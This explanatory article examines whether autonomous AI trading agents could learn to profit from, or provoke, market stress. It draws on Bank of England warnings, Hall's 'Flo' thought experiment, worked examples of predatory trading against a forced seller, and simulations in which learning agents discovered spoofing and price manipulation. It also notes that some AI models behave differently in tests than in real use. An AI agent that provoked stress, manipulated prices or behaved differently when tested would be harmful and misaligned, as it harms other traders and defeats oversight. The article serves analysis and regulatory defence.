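# Autonomous AI trading agents that learn to exploit or provoke market stress

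## What has the Bank of England warned about, and how near is it?

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies risks to the financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them, warned that advanced AI trading models might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. The warning takes up two sentences of the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), a long report on AI across finance. A trading agent is a program that chooses and places trades itself, rather than advising a person or following fixed rules. Trading firms have used statistical models for decades, mostly inside rules that people wrote. When an agent learns its own strategy, its builders specify the goal, usually profit, and leave the method to training.

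### How a fall in prices feeds on itself

A hypothetical fund holds £100 million of government bonds, bought with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of borrowed money. Its lender requires the fund's own money to stay at 8% or more of the value of its holdings. Another investor then sells a large block of the same bonds. The buyers at the current price run out, the seller accepts lower offers, and the price drops 4%. The change in price that a trade itself causes is called its price impact. Its size depends on liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far.

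The fund's bonds are now worth £96 million. It still owes £90 million, so its own money has shrunk to £6 million, or 6.25% of the holding, which is below the limit. To get back to 8%, it has to shrink the holding to £75 million by selling £21 million of bonds. This is forced selling, which means a trader must sell at any price, usually because of borrowed money or a risk limit. These sales also have a price impact. If they push the price down another 2%, the fund loses a further £1.5 million and must sell about £17 million more. Other funds with similar loans hit their own limits as the price falls. Here, "market stress" means a period of sharp price moves and scarce liquidity, in which forced selling is likely.

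Trading can amplify market stress without any AI involved. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, hedge funds (private investment funds that often trade with borrowed money) cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), funds reducing their borrowed positions amplified the rise in bond yields (which rise when bond prices fall) in some markets, including Britain's. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes the same effect in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections that November. A badly behaved agent would therefore be setting off a process that already exists and sometimes starts by itself.

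Suppose a trading agent in the same market is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to favour the actions that earned more. The agent can buy, sell or wait, and the obvious reward is profit. It might happen to borrow some bonds, sell them just before the fund's forced sales and buy them back 2% cheaper. The profit is the same whether the agent predicted the fall or helped to cause it, so in both cases training strengthens the choices that came before the profit.

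### Val and Flo

The idea goes back at least to May 2024, eleven months before the committee's report, when Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the FPC, gave a speech at the University of Exeter. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagined what he called deep trading agents. These would be neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules) that choose and carry out trading strategies. Hall said that the views were his own, that the analysis was "an extended thought experiment", and that he was not describing anything he saw in the market at the time.

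One of Hall's two imagined agents, "Val", trades on fair value, the price that would reflect all available information. It learns from past prices and economic data, then buys assets priced below fair value and sells those priced above it. Its managers add risk limits and can adjust it further with human feedback. Hall expected such an agent to beat human traders in calm times, attract their capital and so drive them out, much as machines had already replaced people who raced to trade by hand on new economic data, as Hall once did. He also expected prices to become more accurate.

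Hall worried about what happens when conditions shift. His first reason was that neural networks can fail abruptly. His example was an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon with great confidence after a change in the pixels too small for a person to see. A small change in prices might flip a trading signal in the same way. His second reason was crowding. As more money follows one strategy, returns shrink, and traders borrow more to keep them up. As a young trader, Hall had seen this happen with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed after the Russian crisis of 1998.

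Hall admitted that a population of Vals might be as varied as human traders if they used different data and time horizons. He described his view that they would converge instead as an "intuition". His remedies were conventional: limits that halt trading after losses, human oversight and a kill switch. Firms could also use neural networks only to discover trading signals, then put those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. He understood that firms were already doing this.

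"Flo" trades on what others are about to do. If an asset is already cheap but more selling is coming, Flo sells, which pushes the price further from fair value. In the example above, Flo would trade mainly on how close the fund is to its lender's limit rather than on what the bonds are worth. Some high-frequency algorithms already send small orders to test how the market responds, or trade ahead of the rest of a large order once they detect it. Hall extended this by imagining Flo trained by reinforcement learning in a market full of other learning agents.

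Sudden shifts in supply and demand hurt Val, but Flo can gain from them. Hall asked why Flo would not then act to make them more likely or larger. At the extreme, it might learn that instability is most profitable, and so amplify any external shock. Nobody would notice this on an ordinary day. Hall also worried that agents like Flo would learn to collude, and cited a simulation study in support.

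The argument establishes little more than an incentive. To act on it, Flo would need positions large enough to move prices and a training history in which moving prices had been profitable. Hall showed neither and did not claim to. He also granted that human traders have the same incentive, which regulators already address through rules against market abuse, but Flo's manager might not know that Flo has it. He therefore wanted trading agents to be trained on the regulators' rule book and stress-tested for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks, as well as for solvency.

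### What the committee wrote

The FPC's April 2025 version is shorter and more guarded. It says that if firms give advanced AI trading models more autonomy, the models might find weaknesses in other firms' strategies and exploit them in ways that set off or amplify price movements. The committee warned that "models might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit", and so might "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events". It also named collusion and other forms of market manipulation as a separate risk, and added that such behaviour could emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness".

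The warning rests entirely on a scenario. The committee cited no real or simulated case of a model that learned to cause stress, and it did not specify how big an agent would have to be, in which market, or how it would learn to do this. "Advanced AI trading models" could cover many techniques, and the passage does not mention reinforcement learning. Hall made that link. The report does cite his speech, but a few paragraphs earlier, on whether a market full of AI traders would be less resilient to shocks, which is the problem he illustrated with Val. It is an inference that the sentence about stress draws on his other example, Flo, but a safe one, because the reasoning is the same and Hall sat on the committee.

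### Four behaviours that get run together

Herding means many traders doing the same thing at once without intending the combined effect. If ten agents built on the same purchased model all sell in response to a 4% fall, they will deepen it, even though each may be working as its owner intended.

Exploiting stress means profiting from stress that something else caused. For example, an agent might buy the fund's bonds during the forced sale and resell them a week later, once the price has recovered. This also helps the market, because the agent is buying when few others will.

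Provoking stress means trading in a way that makes stress more likely or worse, and profiting from it. The agent does this by selling while the fund is still just inside its limit, to push the price down far enough to force the fund to sell, and then buying back at the bottom. Flo also provokes stress by amplifying an outside shock.

Tacit collusion is when rivals keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or message between them. It can hurt customers even if it doesn't cause a crash. For example, two agents that supply most of the quotes in a bond might both settle on poor prices because each has learned that undercutting the other starts a price war in which both earn less.

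Press accounts often blur the distinctions between these risks. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI agents in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She warned that trading agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in stress, as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. This is herding, which the Bank has also set out to simulate, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). But the headline on Constantin (2026), *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, suggests that agents could cause the stress themselves. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying the Financial Times in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), described a study of collusion as one of price manipulation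 and turned to herding in the next sentence.

These risks call for different remedies. Rules against market abuse apply to agents that manipulate markets or provoke stress, but they do little about agents that sell at the same time without doing either. For that problem, the FPC looked to its existing work on how much investment funds borrow. The committee also acknowledged that AI might reduce herding. Better risk management could leave fewer borrowers caught out by a price move, and more customised portfolios could make investors' holdings less alike.

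### How near are such agents?

On the evidence so far, the danger the Bank of England has warned about is not very near, at least among large regulated firms. For its 2025 report, the Bank spoke to market contacts about model-driven hedge funds and firms that trade with their own money. Autonomous AI trading models did not appear to be in widespread use. Firms were experimenting with them, but any neural networks they used in live trading mostly operated within set rules and with a person involved. Hall had cited a similar finding from the Dutch markets regulator in 2024, that traders relied mainly on fairly simple statistical models, though most thought reinforcement learning was promising.

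The reasons are practical. Predicting a price is a well-defined task, and markets such as shares and currencies provide plenty of data for it. An autonomous agent must also decide when and how much to trade, adapt as other traders react, and stay within the law and the firm's appetite for risk. Learning all that takes far more good data, which many markets lack, and neural networks can behave unexpectedly in conditions they weren't trained on. They could run up large losses for reasons that the firm's risk managers cannot reconstruct, or break the rules on market abuse. Because stress is rare, such an agent would have learned least about it. This makes accidents in a crisis more likely, but it also makes it harder for an agent that learns only from historical records to discover that crises are profitable.

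The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK markets, survey firms about their use of AI every couple of years. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms reported using AI. Of the uses they listed, 55% involved some autonomous decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of respondents to the full survey had AI agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within defined limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of respondents, whereas the 2024 autonomy figures are shares of uses, so the two sets are not directly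 comparable.

The two 2% figures do not show a trend, because the 2024 figure is a share of uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. About 100 firms completed the full 2026 survey, so 2% is roughly two firms. These categories also cover agents in any part of the business, not just trading. On trading specifically, 凤凰网 reported that fewer than one firm in ten expected to let agents execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, also reported that autonomous trading remained limited.

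Human traders agree, though they have a stake in the question. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), they said that rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while. A bigger weakness in the evidence is the survey's coverage, because it relies on self-reports from UK-regulated firms, and a trading firm abroad can buy and sell the same bonds without being surveyed.

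The FPC's judgement has stayed much the same, but its tone has grown more urgent. In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In March 2026 the FPC found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. A key reason was that firms thought the risks of unpredictable systems outweighed the gains. The FPC expected that calculation to shift as the technology improved, perhaps suddenly. It also pointed out that a firm weighing its own costs and profits has little reason to consider the harm to everyone else if markets become more prone to sharp moves.

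By November 2026, the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited. But after recent incidents in which agents had acted against their developers' intentions, the Bank of England recorded the committee's view that firms should test and monitor whether agents stay within their objectives and the rules, rather than assume they do. The committee's discussion of agents in markets covered common responses to the same information and self-reinforcing interactions, but not agents that make stress more likely because they profit from it. Hall's public concerns were broader. A week before the November meeting, his last on policy before his term ended, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported his warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

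## How could causing stress pay, and what would stop it?

Hall's imagined agent Flo would need a way to make money from other traders' distress, and economists had described one two decades earlier. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a market in which one large trader has to sell and the other large traders know it. The others sell too, wait for the price to fall further, then buy back at the lower price. The paper's term for this, predatory trading, also covers trading that forces the first trader to sell.

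### Selling alongside a forced seller

In their simplest example, two funds each hold 8 units of an asset priced at 116, and every unit sold lowers the price by 1. One fund gets into trouble and must sell everything. If it sold alone, it would push the price down to 108 and receive 112 per unit on average. But the healthy fund sells its 8 units at the same time, so the price falls to 100 and the troubled fund receives only 108 per unit on average. The healthy fund then buys 10 units as the price recovers to 110. Its selling costs the troubled fund 32 in total, and the healthy fund gains the same amount.

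The healthy fund keeps selling even below 110, the level at which the price will eventually settle, because it knows more forced sales are coming. It sells its last unit at about 101 and buys it back at about 100.50.

Predation works best with few predators, because when there are many, each hurries to buy before the others and the price overshoots less. If healthy traders have enough spare capacity, they buy straight away and the price rises. Brunnermeier and Pedersen argued that this capacity must sometimes run short, because money held back for a crisis earns nothing until one comes.

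They also considered traders who must sell once their wealth falls to a certain level. Others can then drive a solvent trader down to that level, and its forced sales may do the same to the next trader. Two predators may be able to do this together when neither could alone. After Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, one of its principals made a similar point by comparing the fund to a seller of hurricane insurance. Selling more insurance doesn't make a hurricane more likely, but in markets, people who know who sold the insurance can cause the disaster it covers.

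### A worked example

Suppose a bond's price is 100 and each unit bought or sold moves it by 0.1. A fund must sell 50 units if the price reaches 95. A trading agent borrows 50 units and sells them, which is called selling short. This pushes the price from 100 to 95, so the agent receives 97.5 per unit on average. The fund then has to sell its 50 units, which pushes the price down to 90. The agent buys back 50 units, which raises the price from 90 to 95, so it pays 92.5 per unit on average. It makes 5 per unit, or 250 in total.

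With no forced seller, the agent's purchases lift the price from 95 back to 100. It pays 97.5 on average, the same as it received, and gains nothing. Its profit when the fund is forced to sell therefore comes entirely from the fund's price impact. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this to distinguish predatory trading from price manipulation, in which traders profit from their own price impact.

Adding a cost of 0.5 per unit traded makes each attempt cost 50, because the agent trades 100 units in all. A successful attempt makes 200 after costs and a failed one loses 50, so the agent breaks even if it triggers the fund one time in five.

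An agent risks much less by amplifying a shock than by starting one. If an outside shock has already cut the price to 96, selling 10 units is enough to trigger the fund's selling. The agent sells at 95.5 on average, the fund's selling takes the price from 95 to 90, and the agent buys back at 90.5 on average. It gains 50, less 10 in costs. The break-even chance of success is still one in five, but a failed attempt now loses 10 instead of 50.

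The break-even chance doesn't depend on the size of the agent's trade, because the gain and the cost both grow in proportion to it. If the agent sells q units, the fund sells F units, each unit sold moves the price by λ and trading costs c per unit, the gain is qλF and the cost is 2qc, so the break-even chance is 2c / (λF). It falls when trading is cheaper, the market is thinner or the forced sale is larger.

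### Profiting from one's own price impact

A trader can sometimes profit without a forced seller by making a round trip, a series of trades in which purchases and sales cancel out. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, showed that if price impact is permanent and stays the same over time, only linear impact rules out a profit from the round trip alone. Impact is linear when a trade twice as large moves the price twice as far, and a sale lowers the price as much as an equal purchase raises it. The worked example has linear impact, so its agent gains nothing without the fund.

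If purchases move the price more than sales do, a trader can profit by buying over several rounds and then selling over several more. A trader can also profit when liquidity improves rapidly. In one example from Huberman and Stanzl, the price starts at 10, and each unit traded moves it by 1 in the first two rounds but not at all in the third. A trader who buys one unit in each of the first two rounds pays 11 and 12, then sells both in the third at 12 for a profit of 1. Buying ten units in each of the first two rounds would raise the profit to 100.

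Stress usually does the opposite, because it makes liquidity worse. This route then fails, since buying back in a thinner market pushes the price up too far. An agent that provokes stress therefore usually needs someone else to be forced to sell. Its gain also depends on when price impact increases. In the worked example, the gain before costs rises from 250 to 375 if price impact doubles when the fund starts selling and stays doubled, but falls to 125 if it doubles only after the fund has finished.

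### How a learner could find the strategy

The agent can learn to cause stress from a pattern linking prices, trades and rewards, without its program representing a fund, a loan or a crisis. A few chance runs in which it sells 50 units and buys them back at a large profit could be enough to start this learning. After enough such runs, it might sell heavily whenever the price has slipped towards a level where further falls tend to follow.

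Each step of this can fail, starting with the data. Many agents learn from recorded prices, which don't react to the agents' trades. If the agent sells 50 units in a replay of a quiet day, the next price is still 100, so the fund never reaches its limit and there is no reward to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of trading research, points out that past data cannot show what prices would have followed a different large trade. Recent experiments still have this gap. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), the recorded traders never change their prices or withdraw in response to the learning agents, although one added agent does adapt.

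Replay can still teach an agent to exploit stress, because recorded crashes include the forced sales. If an agent learns to sell when a fund looks close to its limit, its sales will move the price once it trades for real, and could push the fund over that limit. The agent could therefore provoke stress even though it never practised doing so in training.

Crises are also rare. If the fund is vulnerable on one day in a hundred, selling 50 units every day loses 47.5 per attempt on average. The agent has to identify the right day from data it can see, but large funds spread their business across several brokers, partly to keep their positions secret.

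Exploration also costs money, and small experiments make the strategy look unprofitable. Starting from 100, selling and rebuying 10 units loses 10, and doing the same with 40 units loses 40. The trade makes a gain only at 50 units. A learner that increased its trades gradually would lose more as it approached the profitable size, and would probably return to smaller trades. After a fall to 96, the profitable size is only 10 units, so an outside shock also makes the strategy easier to discover.

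Ordinary price movements can also hide the reward. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent in a simulated market with strongly non-linear price impact. The agent traded over 21 steps and had to finish with no holdings. At moderate volatility, it learned a profitable round trip from 500 practice runs without knowing the impact formula. The researchers also tested a volatility based on Microsoft's share price, which was more than five times higher. At that level, neither the agent nor strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market made a statistically significant profit over 1,000 test runs.

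The successful result is also weaker evidence than it appears. The reward formula favoured buying at every step and the rules forced a sale at the end, which partly produced the buy-then-sell pattern. The simulated market had no fund that the agent could push into forced selling, so the experiment tests only whether the agent can profit from its own price impact.

Rivals may thwart the attempt by buying as the price falls. If they buy 10 units while the agent sells its 50, the price stops falling at 96 and the fund never has to sell. The agent sold at 98 on average but must buy back at 98.5, so with trading costs it loses 75. This protection is weakest in a general panic, when potential buyers may also be short of money.

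### What a simulator or live trading changes

A reactive simulator, in which prices respond to the agent's trades, removes the problem with replay. It also lets the agent explore without risking real money and lets designers stage as many crises as they like. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), large orders use up the best available prices, and other simulated traders respond to the imbalance. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) builds a price impact formula into training, because agents that ignore their impact trade too often and appear more profitable than they are. *TradeFM* (2026) presents a model that generates realistic streams of orders, and proposes using it for stress tests and to train agents in a market that responds to their trades.

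These tools exist mainly to help agents trade more cheaply and safely. The same realism would make provocation easier to learn, but only if the simulator also included a borrower who is forced to sell when the price reaches a certain level. An agent could not learn the strategy in the worked example from a price impact formula alone. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (Dicks and Gebbie, 2022) placed one learning agent in a simulated market that responded to its trades, where the other traders followed simple rules. The agent's task was to sell a block of shares at low cost, and most of the market's statistical properties persisted. Cost is another barrier. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (2025) describes simulations with many interacting traders as prohibitively expensive, and recommends training on historical data while allowing for the worst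 case.

Learning in a live market removes the replay problem because the market actually responds to the agent's trades. But crises are still rare, and every failed experiment costs real money. Rivals and position limits remain obstacles however the agent was trained.

### Citigroup's bond trades in August 2004

Human traders have already shown that a disruptive trade can pay. The *Final Notice* (2005) from the Financial Services Authority, the UK regulator at the time, describes such a case. Four government bond traders at Citigroup, a large American bank, spent about two weeks developing a strategy they nicknamed "Dr Evil". On the morning of 2 August 2004, they bought about 66,000 bond futures, which are contracts to buy bonds at a later date. Futures prices rose, and bond prices rose with them.

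The traders then sent 188 sell orders in 18 seconds to MTS, an electronic platform whose rules required dealers to keep offering firm prices. They sold about €11.3 billion of bonds there, close to a normal day's trading. The amount on offer in the 119 bonds they targeted fell from about €12.4 billion to €195 million within ten minutes. Prices of a sample of the bonds fell 0.15% to 0.37%. The traders had sold more than they meant to, and about an hour later they bought back €3.8 billion of bonds, some at lower prices than they had sold at. They made a profit of $18.2 million that day. Some dealers stopped quoting for up to three days.

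In this case, the traders took advantage of dealers who had to keep quoting, whereas the worked example relies on a fund selling. In an early email, another trader on the desk proposed to "drive up" futures before selling the bonds, and mentioned that the strategy might help remove smaller dealers from the market. But the Financial Services Authority found that the strategy had changed since then, that Citigroup had not deliberately set out to disrupt MTS, and that the trade's success had not depended on distorting prices. It judged the firm careless, took the profit and added a £4 million penalty.

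This makes the case more relevant to learning agents, which could also cause disruption without intending to. An agent rewarded only for that day's profit would have learned to do the same thing again.

### Limits, halts and kill switches

A position limit can prevent the strategy. With a cap of 40 units, the agent in the worked example can push the price only to 96, and the fund is safe. But the same cap doesn't protect the fund if a shock has already cut the price to 96. Five agents capped at 10 units each could also push the price to 95 together. Limits would have to tighten as liquidity falls, and someone would have to monitor the agents' combined position.

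Limits would also have to apply during the day. Citigroup's desk had only overnight limits, and its position during the day reached more than four times the overnight level. Two days after the trades, MTS capped trading volume at €1 billion in any two minutes, or a share of recent average trading if that was higher. It dropped the rule five weeks later.

Loss limits protect the firm more than the market. Once the agent has sold its 50 units and the price is 95, it has a profit of 125 on its books, so a loss limit would not stop it. A loss limit might cut short a run of failed experiments and so slow the agent's learning. But Hall also warned that similar loss limits across firms can make traders sell together.

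Trading halts reduce the reward by giving other buyers time to arrive. Brunnermeier and Pedersen modelled a halt followed by an auction in which all orders trade at one price. In this model, predators stop selling because they can no longer sell step by step on the way down. They still hold back from buying, and some of the overshoot remains. If a halt in the worked example brings in buyers for 30 of the fund's 50 units, the price falls only to 93, the agent's gain drops from 250 to 100, and the agent needs to succeed half the time to break even.

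Banning short sales while prices fall, as American regulators did in the 1930s, would stop an agent that has to borrow the bonds, but not one that already owns them. Rescuing the troubled fund eliminates the predator's profit, though Brunnermeier and Pedersen noted that expecting rescues may encourage traders to take more risk.

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden suggested exploring safeguards that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She compared them to kill switches and to circuit breakers, which pause trading after large price moves. One difficulty is that orders can go out before anyone notices a mistake. Citigroup's traders sent their orders in 18 seconds but took more than ten minutes to realise that they had sold too much. A switch that blocks all orders could also do harm if it is triggered after the agent has sold and before it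 has bought back, because the market would lose a buyer when buyers are most needed. A better design would still allow trades that close positions.

### Testing for a hidden incentive

In addition to his stress tests for hidden incentives, Hall proposed testing agents in simulated markets alongside other learning agents. For the worked example, a tester could run the same market twice, once with the fund close to its limit and once without the fund. An agent that sells more in the first run is at least exploiting the fund. If its sales also push the price to 95, it is provoking stress.

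Such tests have limits. Citigroup's traders tested their software with a few live trades, which gave no sound basis for predicting the effect of a huge one. An agent that keeps learning can change after testing. Breeden also cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

UK authorities have not announced a test of this kind. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance, and asked it and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. Breeden (2026) rejected the charge on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She pointed to the Bank's rules on model risk, its surveys and its regular meetings with firms, and said the FPC had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

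Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable. The Bank was studying scenarios for AI investment and adoption across the economy, and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. She also described research simulations of herding among trading agents. None of this work would show whether a particular firm's agent had learned to profit from causing stress.

The simulation work includes *Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The partners are building a simulated market in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, act as portfolio managers. They will compare how these models and managers that follow fixed rules interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints. The main aim is to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike.

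The poster for BIS's *Project Logos* also lists plans to examine amplification under stress and to test ways to change the agents' behaviour. In her speech, Breeden said such work could explore whether to build public policy aims into agents' objectives. On 4 June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

Logos is mainly a study of herding. To study provocation, the partners would need agents that learn from their profits, prices that respond to each agent's trades, and a borrower close enough to its limit that an agent could push the borrower past it.

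## Have learning agents discovered market manipulation by themselves?

Learning agents have discovered market manipulation by themselves in simulated markets. They have found ways to profit by pushing prices or misleading other traders, in one case when the agent could only buy, sell or wait. None of the main experiments shows an agent learning to cause a crisis.

Market manipulation means trading or placing orders to give a false signal or push a price to an artificial level. An agent can discover it only if the researchers haven't listed it among its options. If the options are "trade honestly" and "manipulate", the agent merely learns under what conditions manipulation is profitable.

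### Buying, selling and waiting

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) let a program buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, 800 times in each run of a simulated market. The program used a genetic algorithm rather than reinforcement learning. It began with 10,000 random lists of trades, kept the 400 most profitable, and made new lists by combining and randomly altering them. It repeated this for 1,500 generations.

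In the best final list, the program bought heavily near the start, which pushed the price up. The other 900 traders partly followed trends, so the price kept rising after the program slowed its buying. The program then sold at the higher price. Its trades made price swings larger, but Mizuta did not report a crash.

Mizuta also ran the search with the program's price impact removed, as happens when an agent trains on recorded prices. With the best list from this search, the program mostly bought shares while they were below fair value, and the manipulation disappeared. This supports the view that agents are unlikely to discover manipulation from recorded prices alone.

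Mizuta ran the search only once, and the other traders used the same random numbers in every simulation. The program therefore found a fixed sequence of trades for one market, which might not work in any other. Trends were also easy to start, because the maximum weight that the other traders could put on past price movements was 100 times the maximum weight on fair value. Those traders could not learn to distrust a trend that someone else had created.

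The reinforcement learning agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained also chose only how much to buy or sell. They compared it with a conventional method that used the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate its parameters. At moderate volatility, the conventional method lost money on average after learning from 500 simulated orders. With 5,000 orders, it earned about a fifth as much as the agent, which had needed only 500 practice runs. A firm's agent might therefore find a manipulative strategy that the firm's analysts would miss.

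The agent's profit was still small, roughly a third of what a simple buy-then-sell strategy earned with full knowledge of the market, and no other trader could adapt to the agent.

### Misleading other traders with orders

Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders misread supply or demand. It exploits the order book, which lists the buy and sell offers waiting at each price. For example, a trader who wants to sell might place large buy orders to make demand look strong, sell at a higher price, and then cancel the buy orders.

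Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, built spoofing into their simulated trader's options. The trader moved through a small grid of portfolio positions towards a target, and could make each purchase or sale honestly or manipulatively. The researchers calculated the best choices from a complete description of the market, so the trader did not have to discover anything by itself.

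When honest and manipulative trades cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most positions. A fine that raised its cost from 1 to 4.53 eliminated it. Reducing its reliability was less effective, because spoofing remained a best choice in some positions even when it worked only one time in ten. In a separate simulation using share index prices, spoofing returned an average of 7.68% over 92 days, compared with 6.85% for honest trading. That gap is small relative to the standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

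*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) came closer to showing that an agent can discover manipulation by itself. The simulated market had 1,010 other traders, ten of which predicted price moves from the order book. The agent learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. Its reward was the profit from each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

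Byrd first limited the agent to buying immediately, selling and waiting, and it made about $405 a day. Byrd then let it place, refresh and cancel buy orders slightly below the current price as well. None of these actions is spoofing by itself, but the agent learned to combine them into spoofing. With orders of 1,500 shares, it made about $121,000 a day, mainly at the expense of the ten order-book traders. A spoofing strategy Byrd wrote by hand made about $89,000.

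The agent did discover spoofing, but the discovery was easy. Byrd had already written a spoofing strategy using the same set of actions, so the agent had all the actions it needed. The ten victims followed a fixed rule and kept reacting to false orders no matter how much they lost. The spoofing took money from them and made other traders' profits more volatile, but Byrd did not report a market collapse.

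In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (November 2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out the conditions under which any algorithm that finds the best strategy would learn to spoof. They modelled a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell and earns the gap between its two prices. Its goal was to maximise profit minus a penalty for holding a large position. Spoofing was not an explicit option, but the best strategy sometimes placed a large order on one side of the order book and then an order on the other.

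They tested their conditions on Nasdaq data from April 2023. Market orders to sell Apple shares arrived about ten times as often when sell orders dominated the order book as when buy orders did, so a large false sell order could attract real sellers. For every share they examined, an algorithm would learn to spoof at some level of risk tolerance. Market makers more willing to hold large positions would spoof more, and a narrower gap between buying and selling prices made spoofing less attractive.

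No algorithm traded on Nasdaq in this study, and the calculation assumes that other traders would keep reacting to the order book in the same way even if spoofing became common. When two market makers' algorithms learned while trading in the same simulated market, they came to coordinate, and one or both profited from the other's false orders.

### Misleading other traders with words

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) trained a reinforcement learning agent that chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative its social media posts should sound. A language model wrote the posts, and another trader bought or sold according to the mood of the posts it read. Both traded on a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders, and the agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value.

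Once the other trader could see its posts, the agent's average daily profit rose by 50%, from about $530 to $800, and the other trader's losses grew by 14%. The agent had no information about what its posts did, and learned by trial and error which mood of post made money. But Byrd had given the agent the ability to post and paired it with a trader that could not learn to ignore the posts. Profits also varied so much from day to day that the 50% is only a rough estimate.

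Researchers built more of the manipulative behaviour into other recent simulations. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) represented manipulation by rewarding agents for following price trends and trading often. In *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), agents promoted an asset and then sold it, but they were following assigned roles.

Language-model agents have crashed simulated markets, but through herding rather than manipulation. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three language models reacted to news and falling prices, then filled a simulated market with agents that reacted the same way as the models. One fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because they all sold at about the same time. In another test, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

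These agents had not learned that crashes were profitable, but whoever planted the headline could have profited by selling first. An agent like Byrd's, which learns what to post from the profit that follows, might find an easy way to provoke stress in a market full of agents that read headlines. Neither study combined the two kinds of agent.

### Evidence from real markets

None of these studies documents a learning agent manipulating a real market. Hall's 2024 warning was also about future agents, but more AI agents have started trading since then. According to Wang and Saxena, the American retail broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, though those agents may not learn from their own profits.

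The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no learning agent has discovered market manipulation by itself. Public market data don't show who placed each order, so outsiders cannot reconstruct one agent's sequence of orders and cancellations. Opportunities for manipulation do exist. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that 31% of large orders on a cryptocurrency exchange could have been used to spoof the market. Human traders already spoof markets. In 2020 alone, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, resolved 16 spoofing cases, including one for a record $920 million.

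### Who intended the manipulation?

The US ban on spoofing depends on intent, covering "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. But if a firm asks an agent only for profit and the agent learns to spoof, nobody at the firm has intended to cancel any particular order. Byrd concluded that such accidental spoofing may not currently break the rule. Mizuta cites a legal scholar's similar argument that an agent's builder who never meant to manipulate the market might escape responsibility under US law.

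Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit, the effect of an order also matters. Manipulation includes placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. An agent's orders could meet that definition even if no one at the firm knew about them. Criminal charges are harder to bring because they generally depend on a person's state of mind.

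In one kind of spoofing that Cartea and colleagues found, their market maker does better if another trader accepts its large, misleading order, because it can then quickly reverse the trade at a profit. A ban on orders placed with intent to cancel is a poor fit for an order that the market maker can profit from completing, but a test based on misleading signals could still cover it.

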